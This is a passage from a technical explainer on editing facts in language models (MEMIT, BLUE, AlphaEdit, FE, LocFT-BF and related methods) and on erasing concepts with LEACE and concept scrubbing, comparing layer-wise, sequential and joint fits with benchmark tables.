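| MEMIT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| MEMIT without dividing the residual | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The match is partly luck, because the example treats activations as single numbers and assumes the same losses at every layer. In the real model, much of the loss is a change of direction. Liu and colleagues compared each write with the change it caused at layer 8, and found a cosine similarity of 0.34 for writes at layer 4, 0.54 at layer 6 and 0.72 at layer 7. MEMIT uses a direction that suits layer 8 at every earlier layer, but the layers in between change it. The direction would survive exactly only if it were an eigenvector of the product of their Jacobians, and there is no particular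 reason to expect that.

A misaligned change can also overshoot. If it makes an angle θ with the remaining residual, it brings the activation closer to the target only when its length is less than 2 cos θ times the residual's length. At layer 4, where the cosine is 0.34, the limit is about two thirds of the residual's length. In the last row of the table, each layer tries to write the whole remaining residual. The first write therefore overshoots and moves the activation farther from its target, although the later layers more than make up for it.

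An edit can succeed even when some residual remains. MEMIT still made the new answer more probable than the old one for 97.4% of the facts. Chen and colleagues also tried to eliminate the residual in AlphaEdit by multiplying all its updates by a constant. Larger updates improved success on the edited facts but damaged neighbouring ones, and a constant of 0.9, which shrinks the updates slightly, gave the best overall score.

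### BLUE: separate targets for the first and last layers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that dividing one residual among layers is a mistake. They replaced the output of one feed-forward block at a time with the value MEMIT's rule would assign, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. In all three models they tested, the rise was close to 1 at the last critical layer but under 0.1 at the first. When they instead searched for a separate output-derived target at each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

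This comparison makes the division look worse than it is. The test divided the original residual by L − l + 1, so the first of five layers received a fifth of it and the last received all of it. MEMIT doesn't need the first layer to produce the new answer alone, whereas each separately computed target was meant to do so at its own layer. Direction is better evidence. The earlier the layer, the less closely the direction of the divided values matched that of the separately computed ones.

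Another experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to a test of how many layers an edit needs. They went through the critical layers in order, searching for a new target at each one until the loss fell below 0.05, then writing it into the weights. The average numbers of gradient steps were:

| Model | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
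| GPT2-XL | 16.37 | 8.43 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | – |
| GPT-J | 10.47 | 1.68 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0 | 11.10 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | – |

Editing two layers left almost nothing to fix. The layers are still fitted in sequence, but each layer's loss is measured at the model's output with the earlier edits in place. Layer-by-layer fitting can evidently succeed quickly when each target takes the downstream layers into account.

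BLUE (Boundary Layer Update) edits only the first and last critical layers, each with its own target. The step counts support editing two layers, but they come from the first two rather than the first and last. Li and colleagues kept the last layer partly for compatibility with existing methods. In a separate test on Llama3, layers 4 and 8 were the best choice for all four methods they tried.

BLUE greatly improved MEMIT's results on 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3, made in batches of 100. Efficacy, the share of edited facts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one, rose from 65.65% to 99.57%. Generalization to rephrased prompts rose from 64.65% to 94.13%. Specificity, the share of neighbouring facts for which the correct answer stays more probable, rose from 51.56% to 83.77%.

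But MEMIT's original scores are not far from the 50% that random choice between the two answers would give. The long editing sequence had evidently broken the model, and BLUE mostly prevented this. AlphaEdit works better on long sequences, so BLUE raised its efficacy by only about one point, from 98.90% to 99.93%.

Li and colleagues also took the baseline figures from the AlphaEdit paper instead of rerunning those methods. MEMIT's results vary widely with the setup. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficacy of only 5.15% for English CounterFact edits with MEMIT applied to layers 16 to 20 of Llama-3.1-8B.

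Liu and colleagues ran both methods themselves, with all 2,000 edits in one batch. BLUE raised efficacy from 97.4% to 98.4% and generalization from 78.7% to 90.0%. So better targets seem to help with rephrased prompts, even when the baseline works well.

BLUE changes both the number of edited layers and their targets, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Running MEMIT's division on layers 4 and 8 alone could separate them, as could comparing that division with separate targets at all five layers.

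### What BLUE's theorem proves

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that errors grow with distance from the last layer. Writing R*_l for the residual from a separate search at layer l, and R_L for the residual at the last layer, their theorem is

‖Δ*_l − Δ_l‖ ≤ (‖R*_l − R_L‖ + (L − l)‖R_L‖) ‖Q‖

Here Δ*_l is the update that the separate search would give, Δ_l is the update from the divided residual, and Q = K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

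The factor L − l is much larger than it needs to be. The triangle inequality gives

‖R*_l − R_L/(L − l + 1)‖ ≤ ‖R*_l − R_L‖ + ((L − l)/(L − l + 1)) ‖R_L‖

For the first of five layers, the factor is 4/5, not the 4 given by the theorem. It never exceeds 1, however far the layer is from the last one. The proof in the appendix derives this smaller factor, then replaces it with L − l in the final line. The theorem is still true, but most of the apparent growth in the factor comes from that replacement.

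The second term is the part of R_L that the rule leaves for other layers. The theorem counts it as an error, but it results from dividing the edit among layers and isn't a mistake in MEMIT.

The first term is more informative because Li and colleagues measured it and found that it grows with distance. But a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the error grows, as they acknowledge, so the case against dividing the residual rests on the measurements rather than the theorem.

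### Repeating the whole fit

*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) keeps MEMIT's rule but repeats the procedure several times. Each pass finds new targets on the edited model and writes them into the same layers. The passes stop when the edited weights predict the new answers almost as well as the targets do, with perplexities differing by at most 1.

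Repeated passes let the fit return to early layers, which a single pass can't do. If each pass left 36% of the residual and the target stayed the same, two passes would leave 13% and three would leave 5%. In an example on GPT-J, most of the improvement came from repeated writing, since the targets hardly improved.

The results below are for CounterFact, with 1,000 edits at a time. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's most likely next token. PMET is a method related to MEMIT that optimizes separate targets for the attention and feed-forward blocks.

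| Model and method | Passes | Efficacy % | Generalization % | Specificity % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 | 79.00 | 22.00 | 75.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4 | 99.67 | 35.67 | 68.67 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 | 21.67 | 3.00 | 91.67 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 10 | 99.33 | 24.67 | 75.33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 | 99.00 | 75.00 | 69.33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 2 | 99.33 | 80.67 | 66.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1 | 91.67 | 70.33 | 29.33 |
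| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 2 | 14.33 | 9.67 | 6.67 |

On GPT-2 XL, closing the gap between the intended change and the change actually written nearly eliminated edits that failed on their original prompts, but generalization remained poor. An incomplete write therefore can't be the main reason those edits fail on rephrased prompts.

Repetition also weakens the protection of old memories. The least-squares penalty applies only to the change in the current pass, so several passes can add up to a larger change than one pass would allow. That fits the drop in specificity. Llama-2 collapsed on the second MEMIT pass, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 42 to about 9,400. But PMET's results on the same model improved slightly with a second pass.

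To protect neighbouring facts, Baghel and colleagues change the target instead. When they edit the iPad's maker from Apple to Honda, for example, they add a loss term that rewards the model for still naming Apple as the maker of the iPhone 11. This neighbor-assisted version reduced unwanted changes to neighbouring facts by up to 6 percentage points. It doesn't alter how MEMIT divides the edit among layers, so this part of the damage depends on the objective used to find the target.

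### Newer ways to coordinate the layers

Liu and colleagues reverse the order in which MEMIT constructs its targets. Their method, FE, searches at the first edited layer for a target derived from the model's output, then runs the model forward from it and uses the resulting activations as targets for the later layers. These targets are compatible with each other because they all come from one forward pass. The search takes about as much computation as MEMIT's, while BLUE requires two searches.

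FE left 37% of the residual after the first write and 3% after the last. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that even with FE, layers write only about half of what their targets require. If each layer halves the remaining gap, five layers leave 1/32, or about 3%. Incomplete writes matter much less when each layer has its own suitable target. However, FE's final target may be easier to reach than MEMIT's, because it is constructed so that a change at the first layer can produce it.

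In the single-batch comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the results for generated answers that match the new fact exactly were:

| Method | CounterFact, edited prompts % | CounterFact, rephrased % | zsRE, edited prompts % | zsRE, rephrased % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer only | 59.7 | 21.0 | 67.2 | 59.0 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 48.0 | 82.0 | 72.6 |
| BLUE | 96.9 | 60.1 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| FE | 99.8 | 61.0 | 93.0 | 84.3 |

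FE still fits the weights one layer at a time, so its gains over MEMIT don't require a joint fit. Some of the shortfall that seems to come from fitting layers separately is actually due to giving them poor targets. The gap between edited and rephrased prompts remains large on CounterFact, at almost 39 points.

HORSE, the method in *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), makes the residuals at neighbouring layers perpendicular so that they don't duplicate each other. But as with steering vectors at different layers, the next layer transforms a change before adding its own, so two residuals that are perpendicular when added can still overlap by the time they reach the last layer.

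Some evidence suggests that the combined effect of updates to several layers can differ sharply from the sum of their separate effects. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) measures a side effect of MEMIT with a ratio that is 1 for the unedited model and falls as the model gets worse at telling good evidence from bad. All five layer updates together lowered the ratio to 0.62. Each update alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03, and the separate effects added up to a drop of only about 0.03, so testing each layer alone would have missed almost all of the side effect. Removing any one of the five updates undid about half the damage.

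Chen and colleagues fit all the layers jointly. MEMIT's update is the product of two matrices. One holds the residuals, which determine what the layer writes, and the other is built from keys and determines which inputs trigger it. Their method, DOW-KE, keeps a version of the key matrix and treats the residuals as adjustable numbers. Gradient descent trains these numbers at all edited layers together. The loss is computed at the model's output with every update applied, so the weights don't have to match an intermediate target.

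One risk of the wider loss is that a joint fit can make the new answer more likely by changing activations at tokens before the subject, where the model doesn't yet have the information to identify the fact. DOW-KE blocks the direct gradient from those positions. Blocking it raised generalization by about 1 point but lowered specificity by 1.4 points.

Chen and colleagues tested DOW-KE with 2,000 edits in 20 batches, on three models and two datasets. It generalized better than AlphaEdit with BLUE in five of the six settings, by 1 to 6 points, and slightly worse in the sixth, CounterFact on Llama3. They took most of the baseline figures from earlier papers. Long sequences of edits cause their own problems, but *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make successive edits exactly match a single batch fit.

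An ablation on Llama3 gives a fairer comparison because Chen and colleagues adjusted the strength of the joint fit until its specificity roughly matched AlphaEdit's, at about 78%. Generalization was 95.58% with the joint fit and 90.05% with AlphaEdit, so a difference in strength doesn't explain the gain. But the joint fit also replaced the intermediate target with a loss at the output. Training one layer at a time on the same output loss would show how much of the 5.5-point gain comes from fitting the layers together.

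## Does it matter more that layers or that edits are fitted separately?

An editing method can fit facts separately, just as it can fit layers separately. If all the facts are known in advance, MEMIT can fit them together with one least-squares fit at each layer, which is called batch editing. But facts keep changing, so a developer may have to edit a model that already holds thousands of edits. Researchers call this sequential editing, where "sequential" refers to the order of the facts, not the layers.

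Separate edits interfere because they share a weight matrix. An update for one fact changes the output for every key that isn't at right angles to that fact's key, including the keys of earlier edits.

### How AlphaEdit protects earlier edits

For a single fact with key k and residual r, MEMIT adds r kᵀ(C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹ to the weights. The matrix C₀ protects what the model originally knew, but the formula has no term that protects facts added by earlier edits.

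Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added that protection. Their method multiplies each update by a projection matrix P, which removes the directions used by keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It then minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − M₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

Here W holds the current weights, K₁ and M₁ are the keys and target values of the new facts, and K_p holds the keys of all earlier edits. The last term penalizes any change to the output for those earlier keys.

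This helps for a few thousand edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the method's main editing scores with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. With longer sequences, performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000. The protection also depends on the model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Atul Anand found that 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance on MMLU, while the success rate on the edited facts stayed at 100%.

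### A sequential update that equals the batch fit

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, a paper from November 2026, Liu and colleagues show that an editor can add facts one at a time and still get exactly the weights that a batch fit would give. After t facts, the batch solution at one layer is Δ_t = B_tA_t⁻¹, where

A_t = C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_tk_tᵀ

B_t = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + r_tk_tᵀ

A new fact with key k and residual r adds one term to each sum. Since B_t = Δ_tA_t and A_t = A_{t+1} − kkᵀ, the new solution is

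Δ_{t+1} = (Δ_tA_t + rkᵀ)A_{t+1}⁻¹ = Δ_t + (r − Δ_tk)kᵀA_{t+1}⁻¹

The residual r comes from the original model, and Δ_tk is the change that earlier edits already make to the output for this key, so subtracting Δ_tk from r leaves only the change still needed. MEMIT makes the same kind of correction between layers by remeasuring the residual after each write. The editor doesn't need to keep the old facts, because the two sums contain everything the fit uses.

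Liu and colleagues then prove upper bounds on the size of the weights after t edits. They also give an example with a single weight that reaches these bounds. The weight starts at 0, C₀ is 1, and every edit has a key of 1 and a residual of 1. The right total change is about 1, however many edits there are.

| Type of editor | Change added by edit t | Growth of the bound | Example after 10,000 edits |
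| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores earlier edits | r_tk_tᵀ(C₀ + k_tk_tᵀ)⁻¹ | linear | 5,000 |
| Regularizes on earlier edits | r_tk_tᵀA_t⁻¹ | logarithmic | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | (r_t − Δ_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀA_t⁻¹ | constant | 1.0 |

The first two editors overshoot for the same reason that independent fits at two layers do. Each edit is fitted to close the whole gap, although other edits have already closed part of it.

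Liu and colleagues put AlphaEdit in the middle row. However, Fang and colleagues define the residual using the current weights, so the residual already includes the subtraction. If the keys and target values came from the original model and stayed fixed, AlphaEdit's formula would also reproduce its own batch solution. The gap between the two methods in practice may therefore depend partly on which model the keys and targets come from.

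The proof's logarithmic and constant bounds assume that the keys of the edited facts cover every direction. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so the keys from 10,000 edits can't cover them all. For edit sequences of this length, the experiments are better evidence than the bounds.

### What happens over 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one per step. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, losing both the edited facts and general language ability. Batch editing still worked at 10,000, as did the batch-equivalent version. On Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT gave these results:

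| Edits | CounterFact, edited prompts % | CounterFact, rephrased % | zsRE, edited prompts % | zsRE, rephrased % | MMLU % after CounterFact edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 70.5 |

Fitting the edits together prevented collapse but left a large generalization gap. On CounterFact, success was already 44 points lower on rephrased prompts than on the original prompts after 1,000 edits, so interference over a long sequence can't be the main cause of the gap.

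These experiments edit five layers, each with an independent objective. Liu and colleagues also ran batch MEMIT with its usual procedure, in which each layer's fit accounts for changes to earlier layers. After 10,000 edits, it succeeded on 92.1% of edited and 50.1% of rephrased prompts in CounterFact, and on 91.3% and 85.9%, respectively, in zsRE. Compared with the last row of the table, coordinating the layers helped by about one percentage point, whereas fitting the edits separately made the methods fail completely.

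For long sequences of edits, fitting the edits separately matters far more than fitting the layers separately. The comparison doesn't include a joint fit across layers, which might improve results more. The joint fit in DOW-KE improved generalization by 5.5 points, although DOW-KE also changed the loss. When there is only one fact to edit, only the layers can be fitted separately.

The two kinds of separation interact. The exact equivalence holds for a single layer, or for several layers with independent objectives, but in MEMIT's usual procedure a new edit at layer 4 changes the keys at layer 5, so the sums stored for layer 5 go out of date. With targets from the original model, success on zsRE was 88.8%, below the batch fit's 91.3%. Finding each target on the updated model raised success to 98.3% and generalization from 83.7% to 89.9%. On CounterFact, the same change raised success from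 89.7% to 93.8%, but generalization stayed at about 48%.

Rounding errors can also break the equivalence. The fastest version of the method updates the inverse matrix and the weights step by step in 32-bit arithmetic. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B, its success rate was 81.2%, ten points below the batch fit. Recomputing the weights from the two stored sums gave the same scores as the batch fit.

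### Why growing weights do damage

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured how larger weights affect the residual stream. They made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The norm (overall size) of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

Every block adds its output to the same stream, so a block with larger weights contributes more to it. In the unedited model, the feed-forward block of layer 8 supplied about 1% of the combined length of all block outputs. This rose to 7% after editing with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85%, leaving 15% for the rest of the network.

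Penalizing the size of the weight change prevented much of the damage, raising MEMIT's success on edited facts from 49.7%, about chance, to 85.7%. Gupta and colleagues' full method, ENCORE, also stops the search for a target as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely, and it reached 88.8%. ENCORE still fits each layer and each batch separately, so collapse can be prevented without fitting layers or batches jointly.

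Smaller batches usually mean more separate fits, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that MEMIT's performance fell sharply as batches shrank. But *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found that very large batches at a single layer of Llama-3 did worse than a series of smaller ones. Liu and colleagues' equivalence suggests that the number of batches doesn't matter in itself, because with the right update rule it makes no difference to the final weights.

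### Fine-tuning one layer on all the facts

The same mistake seems to explain why fine-tuning long had a poor reputation as an editing method. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that in earlier comparisons the model was trained on one fact until it had memorized it, then on the next, without returning to earlier facts. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first and passes over the whole dataset several times, so every fact gets repeated corrections.

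One experiment compared depth-first and breadth-first training on 1,000 zsRE facts, using an existing fine-tuning method called FT-M on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Depth-first training succeeded on 75.3% of edited prompts and 67.2% of rephrased ones. Breadth-first training raised these figures to 99.7% and 91.8%. When the facts were split into five groups, depth-first training ended with 96% success on the last group but only 51% on the first, while breadth-first training ended with at least 97% on all five.

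Both versions used the same edited weights, the same loss and a batch size of one, so comparing them isolates the effect of fitting edits separately. The comparison shows that a loss at the model's output doesn't protect earlier facts if training never returns to them.

Yang and colleagues' own method, LocFT-BF, makes two more changes. It averages gradients over small batches of facts, which does less damage to general ability, and it edits a location chosen by experiment. The researchers fine-tuned 160 places in Llama-3-8B separately, and nearly all of them could store the new facts almost perfectly. The researchers chose the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22, far later than the layers MEMIT edits.

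The table shows results for 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, measured after the zsRE edits. It was 57.3% before editing. RLEdit is an editor that predicts weight updates.

| Method | zsRE, edited prompts % | zsRE, rephrased % | CounterFact, edited prompts % | CounterFact, rephrased % | General ability % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
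| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 57.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.0 |

LocFT-BF also scaled much further than earlier editors. After 100,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B, it succeeded on 99.8% of edited prompts and 57.6% of rephrased ones. General ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

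These comparisons don't show that the output loss caused the difference, because LocFT-BF also revisits every fact, while AlphaEdit handles them in sequence. Revisiting also requires the developer to keep the old facts and train on the whole collection again whenever new ones arrive. Yang and colleagues measured 0.27 seconds per fact for 3,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B. At that speed, one run over 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours.

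LocFT-BF is more useful for separating the effect of the loss's scope from that of the number of layers. It measures its loss at the output but usually edits one matrix, so no separate fits at other layers can conflict with it. Yet its success on rephrased zsRE prompts is still 23 points lower than on the edited ones. On CounterFact the gap is 66 points, partly because the rephrased prompts begin with irrelevant text. MEMIT and AlphaEdit account for this by putting random text before each training prompt. When Yang and colleagues did the same with LocFT-BF, its generalization on CounterFact rose from 33.2% to 50.9%.

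They also compared LocFT-BF with fine-tuning of the whole network, using the same software library for both. Full fine-tuning shows what happens when one output loss trains every layer together, though it isn't an edit in the sense used here. On Llama-3-8B, it generalized better than LocFT-BF, scoring 87.6% against 79.1% on zsRE and 95.1% against 71.5% on CounterFact. But general ability dropped to 40.4% with zsRE and 31.5% with CounterFact, compared with about 56% for LocFT-BF on both. Qwen2.5-7B lost much less general ability, so the trade-off depends on the model.

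The software implementation had an even larger effect. LocFT-BF's generalization on CounterFact was 33.2% in Yang and colleagues' own code and 71.5% in the library. They attribute such differences to details such as whether the loss is averaged over tokens or examples. A 38-point difference for the same method is a reason for caution about smaller gaps between methods that run on different code.

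### Editors that predict weight updates

Another way to use a global loss is to train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes the gradient for a new fact and predicts a change to the weights. Its training loss measures how the edited model behaves, so the hypernetwork can learn to account for effects on later layers. MEND is a well-known example. MALMEN combines the predicted updates for many facts by least squares, and RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits.

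The global loss doesn't solve the problem of separate edits here either. In Liu and colleagues' tests with one edit per step, MEND's success rate was zero after 300 edits. RLEdit succeeded on 88.0% of CounterFact edits after 300 edits, but on none after 6,000. It did better in Yang and colleagues' tests, which tuned the batch size for each method, although the edited model's general ability declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

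### Side effects that single layers don't show

Separate layers may still matter for side effects. Anand asked whether editing changes how a model weighs its own knowledge against a document, using facts that the edits hadn't touched. For a question q and a passage c that contradicts the model's answer, the measure is

M = log P(passage's answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

M is large and positive when the model strongly favours the passage, and large and negative when it strongly favours its memory. Anand computed the standard deviation of M over 174 facts and divided the value after editing by the value before. A ratio below 1 means that, after editing, the model distinguishes less sharply between cases where it favours the passage and cases where it favours its memory.

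After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio for passages with false claims was 0.62, a compression of 0.38. MMLU accuracy fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. Random weight changes of matched size left the ratio at 0.98. The compression also reduced accuracy from 59.2% to 45.4% when the model answered questions from retrieved documents, some of which were misleading.

Anand then reloaded the original model and applied parts of the saved update. No layer's part had much effect alone, as the previous section described. Leaving out any one layer gave ratios between 0.79 and 0.85.

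These figures suggest that the effect needs several layers at once. If nearly all of it came from interactions between pairs of layers, removing one of five layers would leave six of the ten pairs, and the ratio would average about 0.77. If it came only from groups of three, the average would be about 0.84. The measured range lies mostly between these two values.

A threshold like the activation plateaus described earlier could produce the same pattern if one layer's share of a MEMIT update is too small to cross it. One could help distinguish the two explanations by enlarging a single layer's update until it changes the output as much as the full update does.

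In either case, a loss measured separately at each layer can miss this kind of harm, so developers need to test the complete edit at the model's output, on both edited and unedited facts.

The result doesn't show that fitting the layers separately caused the harm. Anand also edited the model with LoRA, which fine-tunes small additions to the weights using a loss at the output. With cautious settings, LoRA left MMLU accuracy unchanged but reduced the ratio to 0.64, almost as low as with MEMIT. Both methods added their facts in sequence, LoRA one at a time and MEMIT in batches of 100. Repeating the test with all 1,000 facts in a single batch would show whether separate edits caused this damage too.

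## Why must a concept be erased again at every layer?

Standard methods for erasing a concept, such as a word's part of speech, guarantee only that linear classifiers can no longer detect it in the activations. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can often recover the concept from what is left. An eraser fitted to the unedited network may then remove the wrong direction.

### When linear classifiers can only guess

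A linear classifier gives each activation x a score b + w·x. *LEACE* proves that such classifiers can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes' mean activations differ. Having equal class means is called linear guardedness.

The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers train on, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score:

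average of loss(b + w·x) ≥ loss(b + w·m)

Here m is the class mean. If m is the same for every class, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every input the same score, so some constant guess is at least as good. If the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant classifier lowers its cross-entropy.

The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose one class has the value −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise, while the other has 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of cases correctly. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, because the class means in new data will differ slightly.

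### The smallest edit that works

Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the class labels. An edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b therefore works exactly when AΣ_xz = 0, where Σ_xz is the matrix of covariances between coordinates and labels. With two classes, this means that A must send the difference between the class means to zero. Many matrices do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least:

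r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W. This whitens the activations, meaning that every coordinate now has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Multiply by P, which keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening with W⁺, the (pseudo)inverse of W, and subtract the result from x.

To see why this is the smallest change, we can write each original coordinate as a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, with the axes chosen so that only the first few correlate with the concept. Any edit that removes the covariance must set the weights on those few to zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The smallest edit therefore sets only those weights to zero.

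*LEACE* gives a small example. Let x₁ and the concept z each be +1 or −1 at random, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ correlates with z. Setting x₂ to 0 erases the concept with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead sets x₂ to x₁, the value it would have without the concept, for a mean squared change of 1.

SAL (spectral attribute removal) makes the cruder edit because it projects out the concept's directions orthogonally, ignoring correlations between coordinates. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail.

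*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT relies on to predict words. Removing coarse part-of-speech labels took 264 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT seems to use part of speech. But INLP also deletes a lot besides the concept. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment, INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information, while the LEACE method removed all the linear information by deleting only 17. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE both passed control tests that INLP failed.

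### How an erased concept comes back

Suppose layer 1 outputs two coordinates for inputs from two classes of equal size. The class means differ by 4 in the first coordinate. The second coordinate is equally often 1 or −1 for one class and equally often 3 or −3 for the other, so both class means are 0. LEACE removes the difference in means in the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, since its means already match.

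Layer 2 keeps the first coordinate and applies ReLU to the second, which replaces negative values with 0. The second coordinate now averages 0.5 for one class and 1.5 for the other, so a difference in spread has become a difference in means. After layer 2, the difference between the class means is (4, 1) in the clean network and (0, 1) with the eraser at layer 1.

An independent fit at layer 2 uses the clean network, so it removes the direction (4, 1). If we take the covariance to be the identity, this leaves

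(0, 1) − (1/17)(4, 1) ≈ (−0.24, 0.94)

The remaining difference has a length of 0.97, so 97% of the original difference survives. The second eraser also puts a small difference back into the first coordinate, where the first eraser had removed it. With a sequential fit, the measured difference is (0, 1), and the eraser removes all of it. The assumption about covariance hardly matters. With the example's own covariance, and a variance of 1 within each class in the first coordinate, the eraser still leaves 97% of the difference.

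When the edits at each layer are fit independently, steering overshoots because adding the same shift twice doubles it. Erasure doesn't overshoot, since projecting out a direction twice has the same effect as doing it once, but independently fit erasers can miss the direction in which the concept returns. If layer 2 were linear, no difference would return, and a second eraser would be unnecessary.

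Attention can also restore an erased concept, even without much nonlinearity. In part-of-speech erasure, LEACE removes the correlation between each token's activation and that token's own label. The activation for "the" can still help predict that the next word is a noun, and attention can copy this information to the next position.

### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing fits a LEACE eraser at every layer in turn:

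1. Run labelled text up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser to those activations.
3. Run the erased activations through the next layer.
4. Fit a new eraser to the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The labels stay the same throughout, but each fit measures new means and covariances. INLP can't be used at every layer, because it deletes so many dimensions each time that the model's output becomes gibberish.

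Each fit takes little compute, since LEACE has a closed form and can update its statistics one batch at a time. As with other sequential fits, most of the compute goes into getting the edited activations to the next layer. With 32 layers, rerunning the network from the start for each fit takes 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 layer passes over the data. Storing the activations between fits reduces this to 32.

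The main experiment removed information about part of speech from seven language models. The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for a baseline that predicts each token only from how common it is.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
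| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on part of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. But LEACE may exaggerate it too. After scrubbing, three of the Pythia models did worse than a baseline that ignores context, so scrubbing had damaged more than their use of part of speech. The random control deletes the same number of directions but doesn't match the size of the change, and random directions may carry much less of the activation's variance.

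The extra damage may arise partly because LEACE is only locally optimal. Each eraser makes the smallest possible edit at its own layer, given the earlier ones, but the erasers are not chosen to minimize their combined effect on the output. In early experiments, activations at some layers grew without limit, because LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors. The fix was to mix in just enough of SAL's projection to stop the total variance from rising. Any mixture of the two still erases the concept, since both matrices send Σ_xz to zero.

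Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, scrubbed grammatical structure from a small transformer trained to translate or parse sentences. They used parts of the network that scored over 90% on a sentence structure absent from the training data. Scrubbing either phrase boundaries or grammatical dependencies cut that score to almost zero, except when they scrubbed dependencies in the translation task. Accumulated damage from the scrubbing could also account for some of that drop.

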